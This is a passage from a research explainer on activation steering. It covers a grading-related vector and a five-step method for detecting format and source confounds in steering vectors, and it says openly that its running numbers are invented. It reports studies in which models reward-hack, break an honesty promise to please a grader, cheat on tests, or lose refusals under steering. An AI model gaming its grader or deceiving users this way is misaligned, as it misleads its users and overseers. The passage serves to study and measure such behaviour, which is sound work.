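The researchers think the vector changes the model's persona, an idea they had set out a few weeks earlier in *RL creates split personas*. It builds on a theory from Anthropic that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including the assistant. They propose that reinforcement learning then teaches the model to adopt, in each context, the character most likely to earn a reward.

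Suppose a model can pass some programming tasks by cheating. Rewarding the cheating teaches it that cheating is acceptable in general, and also that it is acceptable in tasks like these. Other training tasks weaken or cancel the general lesson but leave part of the narrower one. A vector for automated grading might then make an unrelated task seem more like the tasks where cheating was rewarded, and lead the model to adopt the character it learned for them.

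This would explain why a note about scripts affects murder scenarios and personality questions. It would also fit the near-zero cosine with ruthlessness, because the character's traits would come from an association in the model, not from the contrast set. The separate effects of grader and criterion fit less well, since a single persona's traits should appear together. Several personas could account for this, but as one reader objected, it is then hard to know what result would count against the theory. The post describes the idea as far from proven and lists the steering experiments, then unpublished, among the reasons to believe it.

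Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in a comment on *RL creates split personas*, describes a more direct experiment. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. When grading was salient, the model did whatever it expected to score well, even if that was harmful or deceptive. Elsewhere it appeared aligned, and it showed no sign of the broad malice that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. This supports the idea that such behaviour depends on context, but gives little support for the idea that automated grading brings out a malicious character.

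The main alternative is that the vector gives the model evidence about what will earn a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show that such evidence can have a large effect. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

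The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model much more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward. In the replication's terms, Højmark and colleagues varied the criterion and kept the grader the same.

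This account explains several of the Qwen results well. Steering towards a person should increase sycophancy, because a person may reward warmth and flattery, and steering towards a script should reduce deception, because a script can't be manipulated. The researchers object that there is no reason for an automatic grader to reward letting Kyle die or giving disagreeable answers to everyday questions.

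The replication weakens the first part of this objection. Harm in the agent scenarios followed the criterion, at least at low strength, and a model that expects credit only for the correct result might give less weight to the harm done in reaching it. The objection about personality is harder to answer, because most of those changes followed the grader and the questions had no correct answers for a script to check. ImpossibleBench is a problem for both accounts. A program runs its tests, so under either account steering towards the script should increase cheating.

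The two accounts are hard to separate with steering alone. Højmark and colleagues also say that reward-seeking can depend on context: a model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. In a comment on *RL creates split personas*, its author suggests a training experiment. Developers would reward a model with high grader awareness for using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then ask it what the grader wants. If the model said the grader wants simple language when a user mentions a giraffe, this would suggest that it represents the grader's preferences. A model that had only learned to behave differently in that context would have no particular reason to mention a grader.

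### A game, a machine or an exam

A script may also imply that nothing real is at stake. The researchers mention that the vector may make the model treat its situation as a game to exploit ruthlessly, and one reader thought this more likely than a separate persona. The vampire scene and the remarks about trivia fit this explanation. The vector also has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the contrast between a benchmark and a real-world task, which fits too, though that contrast is a fairly small part of the vector.

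The data can't distinguish the game explanation from the split-persona account, because that account counts beliefs such as "I'm currently in a simulated environment" as part of a persona. The same reader proposed testing the game explanation separately by keeping the automated grader but telling the model that its answer will affect real people. If the harm disappeared, the script's apparent lack of consequences would be a likely cause. If the harm remained, the game explanation would need some other reason for the model to ignore the stated consequences.

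A general contrast between machines and humans probably accounts for some of the vector. The vector has a cosine of 0.54 with the contrast between notes about a machine and a person archiving an answer, which explicitly ruled out any judgement of the answer. That direction therefore accounts for about 29% of the vector's squared length. It wasn't used for steering, so its effect on behaviour is unknown. Preliminary results show that a contrast between an AI grader and a script also changes some of the behaviours. Both graders are machines, so the difference between machine and human is unlikely to explain everything.

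If post-training taught the model to associate "human" with good behaviour, steering away from the human note should cause harmful behaviour even without an automated note. Steering with HG did not cause it. This is evidence against the idea, but it isn't decisive, because HG also removes the presence of a grader.

The last explanation is that pretraining had already linked automatic marking with exams and tests. *RL creates split personas* points out that people sitting exams often think about how to earn marks, so even a model that has only been through pretraining should have some awareness of graders. A model that treats a task as an exam might give the answer the examiner seems to want, in the expected format. This fits the TruthfulQA reasoning, the missing boxes and the idea that steering changes what kind of document the model expects. It less obviously explains the violence in the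 murder scenario, unless the model treats the whole scenario as an exercise, in which case this becomes the game explanation again.

Even the boxed answers don't show where the association came from, because they are common both in written solutions to competition problems, which appear in pretraining data, and in maths tasks whose answers a program checks during reinforcement learning. All the steering results come from one finished model, which had learned from both.

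A better test would compare Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could use the same notes to build grader and criterion vectors for each version, then steer each version with its own vectors. If the vectors already made the earlier version more violent or less agreeable, reinforcement learning couldn't be the original source of those effects. If the effects appeared only after reinforcement learning, the split-persona and reward accounts would both become more likely, but the experiment wouldn't distinguish between them.

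## How to detect and reduce what a vector carries from its source

Without retraining the model, researchers can check whether a steering vector also carries the genre, format or source of the text it came from. The five steps below start with reading the examples and end with steering the model on new kinds of prompt. No study found so far applies all five to one vector, so the running example and its numbers are invented.

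Suppose researchers want a vector for deception. They build one from 100 passages in which someone lies and 100 in which someone tells the truth. Most of the lies come from short stories. To check this story vector, they build an email vector from 100 pairs of business emails. Both emails in a pair tell a customer about the same order, but one hides a delay and the other admits it.

### Step 1: Count the sources and formats

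Researchers start with the contrast set or, for a sparse autoencoder feature, its top-activating texts. They label each text's format, register and source, including which model wrote it, and compare the two halves of a contrast set on these labels. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other common differences: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the way the task is framed.

In the example, 95 of the 100 lying passages are fiction, compared with 35 of the 100 honest ones, a gap of 0.6 in the share of fiction. The other honest passages are explanations and news reports. If fiction shifts the activations twice as much as deception does, in a perpendicular direction s of length 1, the story vector is c + 1.2s, and its cosine with deception is 0.64. The emails have no such gap because both the lying and the honest halves are all emails.

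A large gap between the counts suggests a possible confound, although it does little harm if the attribute barely affects the activations. Equal counts don't rule out an association from pretraining, a difference nobody counted, or a concept that the model represents differently in each format.

An SAE feature has no negative set of texts, so the texts that activate it most strongly have to be compared with the collection they came from. For example, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier labelled 1.8% of the documents in its English web text as how-to pages. If how-to pages made up 40% of a feature's top texts from that collection, they would be about 22 times as common there as in the English text overall.

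People can label 200 passages by hand, but larger sets need a classifier. Wettig and colleagues released one with 140 million parameters that sorts web pages into 24 formats. They trained it on labels from Llama 3.1 405B. On test pages that Llama labeled with at least 75% confidence, the classifier's label matched Llama's 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. Average agreement was 88.9% when the classifier did not have the page's web address, which contrast sets usually lack.

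These figures measure agreement with Llama, not with human readers, and leave out the 21% of pages where Llama was less confident. The classifier's "Creative Writing" category covers stories, novels, poems and lyrics, which suits the story vector, but there is no category for emails or exam papers. The classifier would have to put those in other categories, so the researchers should check how it labels a few of them before using it to count thousands.

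*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) presents a register classifier with 25 categories, developed with 72,504 hand-labelled documents in 16 languages. It can give a document more than one label, so a deceptive email that tells a long story about a lost parcel could reasonably get two. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, was 79%, and rose above 90% when the researchers removed documents with uncertain labels. They conclude that the score is limited mainly by the ambiguity of web text, and cite earlier work in which up to a quarter of web documents mixed several registers.

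### Step 2: Rebuild the vector from another format

The researchers compute the email vector from the same model, layer and token position as the story vector, and compare the two. They also split each contrast set in half and compare the vectors from the two halves. If the halves of each set give nearly identical vectors but the email and story vectors clearly differ, the format affects the result.

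The cause could still be one of two things. In the example, the story vector is c + 1.2s. If the email vector is c, their cosine is 0.64. Now suppose instead that both sets are perfectly balanced, but deception in stories adds a component i₁ and deception in emails adds a component i₂. If all the components have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine is:

(c + i₁) · (c + i₂) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

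A low cosine can therefore mean that the story vector carries fiction, or that the model represents a lie in a story differently from a lie in an email. The cosine between the story vector and the fiction direction s helps to distinguish these two cases, because it is 0.77 in the first and 0 in the second.

A probe that works on new topics may still have learned the format of its training prompts. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly every time. But all the prompts used the same deception template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. It leaves a test across different deception formats to future work. In the story example, a probe that works on both detective stories and romances might likewise have learned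 something about fiction.

Cosines between vectors can also be a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. A vector built from BBH puzzles pointed in a different direction from vectors built from other data, yet it worked on MMLU questions. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors built from different kinds of hint had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering had no effect on behaviour. Some of these vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosines harder to interpret.

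### Step 3: Steer with the format alone

Next, the researchers build a fiction vector by subtracting the average activation on honest emails from the average on honest stories. Neither half contains lies, so deception should mostly cancel. They scale the fiction vector and several random vectors to the length of the story vector, then add each in turn while the model answers the same 100 neutral questions. These are the invented results:

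| Vector added | Deceptive answers | Answers written as fiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| Story vector | 38% | 46% |
| Email vector | 24% | 3% |
| Fiction vector | 15% | 58% |
| Six random vectors | 2% to 9% | 1% to 4% |

A confound is likely if the format vector reproduces much of the effect credited to the concept. Here the fiction vector alone raises deception by 11 points, about a third of the story vector's 34. The effects may not be additive, so fiction doesn't necessarily account for exactly a third of the deception. Some of the fiction vector's effect could also come from subtracting the formality of emails, since the vector represents stories as opposed to emails.

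One random vector is too few for a control, because random vectors can differ widely in their effects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports steering away from deception in a test of fabrication, where a model scored how deceptive the answers were. The average score without steering was 6.2. At a strength of −0.5, six random vectors gave scores between 4.5 and 7.0, while a deception vector taken from prompts that told the model to lie lowered the score to 1.0. At −1.5, the random vectors gave scores between 3.1 and 11.8. The deception vector gave 3.7, so at least one random vector lowered the score more than it did.

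Another vector in the same test, taken from responses in which the model had lied without being told to, raised the score to 35.8 at −1.5. Subtracting a deception vector should lower the score. The increase is far outside the random range, so it probably reflects something specific to the vector, although coherence also fell from 100 to 80. A random control can show that an effect is specific to a direction, but not that the direction represents deception.

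Random vectors may also be too easy to beat, as the GLM-5 test with books on different shelves suggested. A vector for an unrelated but meaningful contrast, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, would be a useful additional baseline.

### Step 4: Classify the steered answers

The concept score shouldn't be the only measure of the output. For each answer, with and without steering, the researchers record its format and register separately from whether it is deceptive. Whoever does the grading shouldn't know which vector was used. A rise in fiction on questions that don't ask for a story suggests that the vector carries the genre of its source, and comparing the two labels shows how far the deception score depends on it:

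| Answers with the story vector | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as fiction | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Not written as fiction | 12 | 42 | 54 |

Among the story vector's answers that aren't fiction, 22% are deceptive (12 of 54), close to the email vector's overall rate of 24%. Most of the story vector's apparent advantage therefore comes from answers that are stories. Some of these may not deceive the user, since a character's lie in a story that is clearly fiction doesn't mislead the reader. The grading instructions should distinguish a lie by a character from a lie to the user.

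Steering determined which answers became fiction, so the 22% is not a reliable estimate of the story vector's effect with fiction removed. The questions still answered in ordinary prose may be those on which the vector had least effect, or those that offered little chance to lie.

The classifiers from step 1 can do this labelling too, but their accuracy was measured on web pages, not on answers from a steered chatbot. They give even repetitive or broken text a format label, perhaps "Spam / Ads", which includes pages stuffed with keywords. In most of their experiments, Henriksson and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens of each document, so a classifier with that limit would miss an answer that turns into a story after that point. Checking a sample by hand, including unsteered answers, would show how often the labels are wrong.

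When a model's training data are public, researchers can also search them for phrases from the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds these exact matches. Tracing a typical answer from OLMo 2 32B through its 4.6 trillion training tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. In one demonstration, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. The search covers both pretraining and post-training data, so researchers can see whether a phrase occurs in one stage or both.

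The researchers could run steered and unsteered OLMo answers through the tool and compare the kinds of document it returns. However, the tool is better at finding distinctive phrases than layouts. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so the tool couldn't match a list of lettered options spread over several lines. It also keeps only the matches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it would probably drop "Once upon a time" and keep the name of an obscure character. It retrieves at most ten documents for each match it keeps.

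The documents OLMoTrace returns are only moderately relevant. A GPT-4o judge gave the top document an average of 1.82 out of 3, and the top five an average of 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The absence of a match doesn't show that a source had no influence, either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was between 30 and 45 points below a competing method's, because each new name broke up the match. A steered model that imitates a genre without copying its exact wording would cause the same problem.

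Another possible tool is the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these descriptions can reveal facts about a text's origin that the model can't reliably state. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a book's historical period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language from the descriptions than from the text itself. The tool can also name some concepts that researchers inject with a steering vector, so it could suggest possible sources for a vector to check, such as "a scene from a novel". But its descriptions often contain false claims, and training it to make fewer false claims also made it less sensitive to injected vectors.

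### Step 5: Test on prompts from other genres

The last step is to test the vectors on prompts from genres that appear in neither contrast set. For deception, these might be product descriptions, code reviews and customer-service chats, each with an opportunity to mislead someone. The researchers measure the deception rate in each genre without steering, with steering and with random vectors. If the story vector works on story prompts but is no better than random vectors elsewhere, its effect depends on fiction. If steering adds characters and dialogue to the code reviews, that also suggests the vector carries features of its source.

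A result may be weak only because the genre offers fewer chances to lie. A good result can also be misleading, because a strong context can suppress the unwanted format. For example, the story vector might produce no fiction in a code review but a lot in response to an open question. The tests should therefore include prompts that leave the format open.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran a particularly strict version of this test. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they built their vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed only what the letters meant. The vector for "expected" should still steer the model towards C if it represents the answer layout, but towards whichever letter now means "expected" if it represents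 the judgement.

The table gives the average effect across four models and three pairs of judgements, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A positive number means steering made the target answer more likely relative to the contrasting answer.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
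| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, a vector that follows the letter and one that follows the intended meaning would give the same result, so the vector looks like a success. When the letters were reassigned, the vector mostly followed the letters, and in two cases it steered against the intended meaning. Gao and colleagues also changed the labels to X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 and shuffled the rows. A vector built to favour C then tended to favour Z or 3, wherever that option appeared on the page. It apparently encoded something like "the third label", which is more abstract than a letter but still part of the format.

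This doesn't happen in every task. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the labels. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they followed the labels overall, but not in Qwen. Separately, Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended evaluations could lead to different conclusions about the same steering, so a multiple-choice question about lying would be a poor substitute for the product descriptions.

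### Vectors that transfer between formats

When the checks find a confound, building the vector differently may help. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the February 2026 paper with the antonym experiment, compares two ways of choosing the attention heads that supply the vector. Opiełka and colleagues built the vectors described earlier, which they call function vectors, from the heads with the most influence on the task. They built a second kind, which they call concept vectors, from heads that responded similarly to prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

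To find these heads, they used 1,050 prompts covering seven relations in three formats. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then ranked the heads by how well these similarities matched a table showing which pairs shared a relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top five heads by this measure and the top five by influence had none in common, and the two top-100 lists shared only six.

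The concept vectors transferred much better. The table shows the change in the probability of "sweet" after "salty –" in the same mixed list of antonyms and translations.

| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | +56 points | +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Mainly French words | +54 points |
| Multiple-choice, English | Mainly an opening bracket | +35 points |

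The pattern held beyond this one example. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Concept vectors built from English prompts raised the probability of Spanish antonyms when the test lists were in Spanish. They seem to strengthen the antonym relation, while the context determines the language.

Concept vectors generally raised the likelihood of the right answer less than function vectors did when formats matched, and they had almost no effect without examples of the relation in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but can't start a new one. A deception vector of this kind might therefore have little effect on a neutral question, even if it carried nothing specific to stories. Concept vectors also still carry some information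 about format, since those from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.55 across different relations.

Looking only at heads that are influential in every format doesn't seem to remove the effect of format. Three heads were among the ten most influential in all three formats, but for the same relation, their outputs on open-ended prompts were still nearly perpendicular to their outputs on multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice prompts also formed their own group when the answer was a word instead of a letter, so the answer letters alone can't explain the difference.

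The transfer result is limited because the researchers chose the heads using the same three formats that later supplied the vectors. A stricter test would choose the heads without any multiple-choice prompts, then build a vector from multiple-choice prompts and check whether the bracket came back. For deception, researchers would need stories, emails and at least one other format to hold out.

### Balanced pairs

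The simplest correction is to rewrite each story in which someone lies so that the person tells the truth at that point, using the same author or model for both versions. Both halves then contain the same proportion of fiction, so its direction s cancels.

A benchmark can easily acquire an imbalance between its training and test instructions, as AXBENCH did. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) found that steering scores on AXBENCH differed considerably between text, code and mathematical concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that the way AXBENCH chose its training instructions caused the difference, but did not establish this. For mathematical concepts, the training instructions came from school mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K, while the test instructions for every concept came from Alpaca-Eval, a set of general requests.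 A vector for a mathematical concept therefore had to work on a kind of request that its training examples lacked. Prompting needs no training examples, so this mismatch may have made it look better in comparison.

For their experiments on Gemma 3, Wu and colleagues drew the instructions for every concept from the pool for text concepts. The training data therefore no longer paired mathematical concepts with school mathematics problems, and the training instructions became more like the test instructions. The trained steering vectors scored about 1.23 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.27 on the 27-billion one, compared with 0.62 to 0.89 on the older Gemma 2 9B. But Wu and colleagues had also changed the models and raised the maximum answer length from 128 to 768 tokens, so we can't tell from these scores how much the new instructions helped. We also can't tell whether steered answers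 became less like school mathematics, because the score measures only the concept, relevance and fluency.

Wu and colleagues also added an answer without the concept for each request, so that both halves had the same requests. The answers remained unbalanced because, as in the original AXBENCH data, different models wrote the two kinds. In one published pair, the request is for minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling. The answer with the concept is a paragraph of elaborate prose, while the other is a plain list. If many pairs differ like this, a vector for gambling will also push the model toward paragraphs. Having the same model write both answers in the same layout would fix this.

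Very tight control can create a new format mismatch. *AmbiSteer* (2026) compares two ways of building a vector that makes a model acknowledge an ambiguous question about an image. One uses complete written answers, and the other uses multiple-choice options. The paper describes the multiple-choice version as more controlled, but notes that its format differs from the open-ended answers the vector has to change. The same would be true of a deception vector built from questions with "lie" and "tell the truth" as options.

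### Averaging over framings

Balanced stories still give c + i₁, the concept as it appears in stories. To reduce i₁, the researchers can build a balanced vector in each of several formats and average them:

average = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose that each format adds its own component with the same length as c, and that all of these are perpendicular. The component from each format shrinks to 1/n of its length, and together they have length 1/√n. The cosine of the average with c is:

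cos = 1 / √(1 + 1/n)

It rises from 0.71 with one format to 0.82 with two, 0.89 with four and 0.94 with eight, so the first few formats help most.

Averaging vectors across formats works only if the formats are really different. If one chatbot wrote all the stories, emails and reports, anything distinctive about how it writes deception would appear in every vector and remain after averaging. Centering subtracts an average over other concepts, so it can remove only what the texts for those concepts share. The same principle was the reason for training a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose, and for separating the grader from the grading criterion.

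Averaging may also weaken the vector on its original kind of text. If i₁ helps the model write a convincing liar in a story, an averaged vector will do that less well. This is acceptable if researchers want to study deception in general, but not if they only want to steer stories.

### Projecting out a format direction

Projection can remove a known direction without new examples of the concept. If f has length 1 and represents the format, the corrected vector is:

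v′ = v − (v · f)f

In the test by Xenos and colleagues described earlier, removing a topic direction this way fully restored the steering score. But projection also removes any part of the concept that lies along f.

For a small example, let fiction be f = (1, 0) and deception be c = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Such an overlap could arise in pretraining if lies are especially common in stories. With the same fiction gap as before, the story vector is:

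v = c + 1.2f = (1.8, 0.8)

Projecting out f leaves:

v′ = (0, 0.8)

The projection removes the 1.2 that came from the contrast set, but also the 0.6 that belonged to deception. The result, v′, has length 0.8 and a cosine of 0.8 with c, so only 64% of the concept's squared length remains. A higher steering strength makes v′ longer but can't restore the 0.6 that belonged to deception.

| Cosine between concept and format | Concept's squared length after projection | Cosine of the result with the concept |
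|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 |

Balanced pairs would have given c itself. But c still points partly towards fiction, so adding it could make the output more like a story. When a model's representations of the concept and format overlap, researchers have to choose between keeping the whole concept and removing all of the format. If the overlap is small, projecting out f removes little of the concept, so it seems sensible to measure the cosine between the email vector and f first.

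The format direction is also only an estimate. If its cosine with the true direction is 0.9, projecting it out leaves 44% of the length of the vector's format component, because √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. If the stories used to estimate it contain more lies than the emails, the estimate will include some deception, and projection will remove that too.

A projection could remove most of a vector's length and leave most of the unwanted behaviour, or remove a small part that has a large effect. Gao and colleagues separated out the part of their vectors that directly affects the choice between answer labels. It had only 15.4% of the squared length but, used alone, kept 96.3% of the vector's effect on the original labels. The only way to find out how much a projection has changed the behaviour is to steer with the corrected vector and classify the answers again.

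Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, propose a way to find candidate directions when researchers don't know which one to remove. They match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and take the difference. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, steer with each resulting direction, and have a language model describe what changed. In a vector built from unsafe answers minus safe ones, they found components related to refusing requests. Removing these from the vector produced targeted changes in behaviour.

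Hiramatsu and colleagues keep directions that are relevant to the positive dataset and have a clear, distinct meaning, and they note that other directions may reflect only style, tone or noise. This filtering step would need to change to detect provenance confounds. Someone looking for traces of fiction in a deception vector would want to examine the stylistic directions first. The relevance check could also let a confound through, because if nearly all the positive texts were stories, a judge might well consider a storytelling direction relevant to them.

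## What this means for steering safety-relevant traits

Safety researchers use steering both to control models and to gather evidence about them. A developer might add an honesty vector to a chatbot so that its users get more honest answers, while a researcher might add the same vector to learn whether that direction in the model causes honest behaviour. Either use can fail if the vector also carries the genre, format or source of the text it came from, but a confound that is acceptable to the developer may still invalidate the researcher's experiment.

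If the honesty vector came from encyclopedia articles contrasted with advertisements, steered answers would become less flattering and more impersonal. The developer may not mind the dry tone, but the model could keep stating falsehoods in it, and a grader could mistake the tone for honesty. A researcher couldn't tell from the drop in flattery whether the model had become more honest, because an encyclopedia has no particular reader to flatter and its style alone could have removed the flattery. The grading vector and the toxic persona feature raise the same problem, since both changed harmful behaviour but it is still unclear what they represent.

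### Side effects on 67 behaviours

A developer also needs to know what else a vector changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They kept only the vectors that changed the target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

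They then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, i and j, they fitted straight lines to the scores and calculated:

side effect of i on j = (average rise in j's score per unit of steering towards i) × (range of strengths used for i)

The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions in a small control test moved the scores by about 0.007. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative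 (unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

These scores depend on the judge. A second model mostly agreed with the judge, but when a person rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, agreement reached the level set in advance for only four.

Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. In the cross-effect matrix, the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, and ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19%. Part of the reason is that steering towards one trait can increase a second, while steering towards the second decreases the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect each way, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the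 same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects.

Cosine similarity with a refusal direction was no better as a safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals. This matters because, as Ong and colleagues note, earlier studies found that steering towards harmless traits or styles can weaken a model's refusals.

### Elaboration as a rival explanation

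Most of the matrix follows a single pattern, in which answers become either more elaborate or more terse. Each vector gets one number, s, for how far it pushes in this direction, and each behaviour gets one number, t, for how it responds:

side effect of i on j ≈ sᵢ × tⱼ

This product accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three models. Steering one way makes the models take more initiative, give more examples and teach step by step, while steering the other way makes their answers short and punchy.

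The pattern could explain some style changes that look like traces of a source. GPT-4o described the effects of some features in Gemma 2 2B as "long introductions" or "unnecessary background". A general push towards elaboration would produce both, whatever texts the features came from, but it wouldn't produce anything as specific as the opening bracket in the antonym experiment. Longer or more structured answers are therefore weak evidence of a provenance confound, while lettered options or instructions to candidates are much stronger.

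Ong and colleagues showed that the pattern isn't an artefact of scoring. In unsteered answers, the main pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance, so the 67 scores don't normally rise and fall together. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in side effects. But the pattern could still come from the contrast sets. Many of the behaviours consist of adding something, such as an example, a caveat or a next step. If prompts that call for these also tend to call for fuller answers, a difference of means will pick up elaboration just as it picks up exam format.

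Researchers could separate the two explanations by building vectors for one trait from two sources, such as brief forum replies and long essays, and contrasting each with texts of ordinary length. If the vectors carry the length of their sources, the forum vector should shorten the model's answers and the essay vector should lengthen them. If elaboration comes with the trait itself, both vectors should change the length in the same direction.

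In the two Gemma models, elaboration accounted for around 70% of the squared size of the significant effects overall, but only 41% to 43% for four core safety behaviours. In Qwen, it accounted for 60% for the safety behaviours. A developer who corrected for elaboration would therefore still have to measure refusals separately.

### Steering compared with prompting

If a vector has this many side effects, a developer might do better to ask for the trait in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting and fine-tuning. They scored how clearly each answer expressed a target concept from 0 to 2, and measured eleven possible side effects. These covered fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, social bias and responses to harmful and harmless requests.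 The combined side effect was:

average over the eleven measures of (loss compared with no steering) / (range of the measure)

Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. One of the most effective methods is trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with side effects averaging 12% of each measure's range.

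The result doesn't depend much on counting all eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. With weightings that concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Still, a developer who needs a very strong effect may accept the damage from steering, and steering strength is easier to adjust than a prompt. The comparison also applies only to controlling a model, since prompting can't show what a particular direction in the model does.

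Some of the damage may come from the training examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the same instruction twice for every training pair, which removes the differences in genre and author found in AXBENCH's original data. But it was told to include the concept in one answer even if the result was not fully coherent, and to address the instruction naturally in the other. A difference of means could therefore push the model towards awkward, off-topic writing. In the prompts used for comparison, the model was also told to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, but it was free to do so fluently.

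Tests in other languages show that measuring the concept alone can mislead. Yang and colleagues chose a strength for each method on English prompts, then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. In the smaller model, difference-of-means steering raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both cases. But it lowered fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance by 0.27 and 0.61. Prompting reduced fluency by less than 0.02 points in both cases. The vectors may have carried some English from their training examples, or the model may be easier to disrupt in languages it handles less well.

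### How far forecasting helps

These results support a pessimistic view of steering, in which every vector has side effects, comparing vectors doesn't reveal them, and a prompt often achieves the same result with less damage. But developers can measure these side effects, and may be able to predict them before steering.

Ong and colleagues' forecast uses only unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steering layer. They also train a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast is:

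predicted side effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The forecast for behaviour i on behaviour j estimates what i's steering vector will look like a few layers later and uses j's probe to measure how far it points towards j. The forecast for j on i uses j's vector and i's probe instead, so it can have the opposite sign.

The method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases for the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance. The new method ranked side effects better overall, and it also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

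The forecast was less good at finding the largest effects. Checking only the top tenth of its predictions would have caught 18% to 23% of those effects, and checking the top half 62% to 69%. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to justify skipping tests of refusals.

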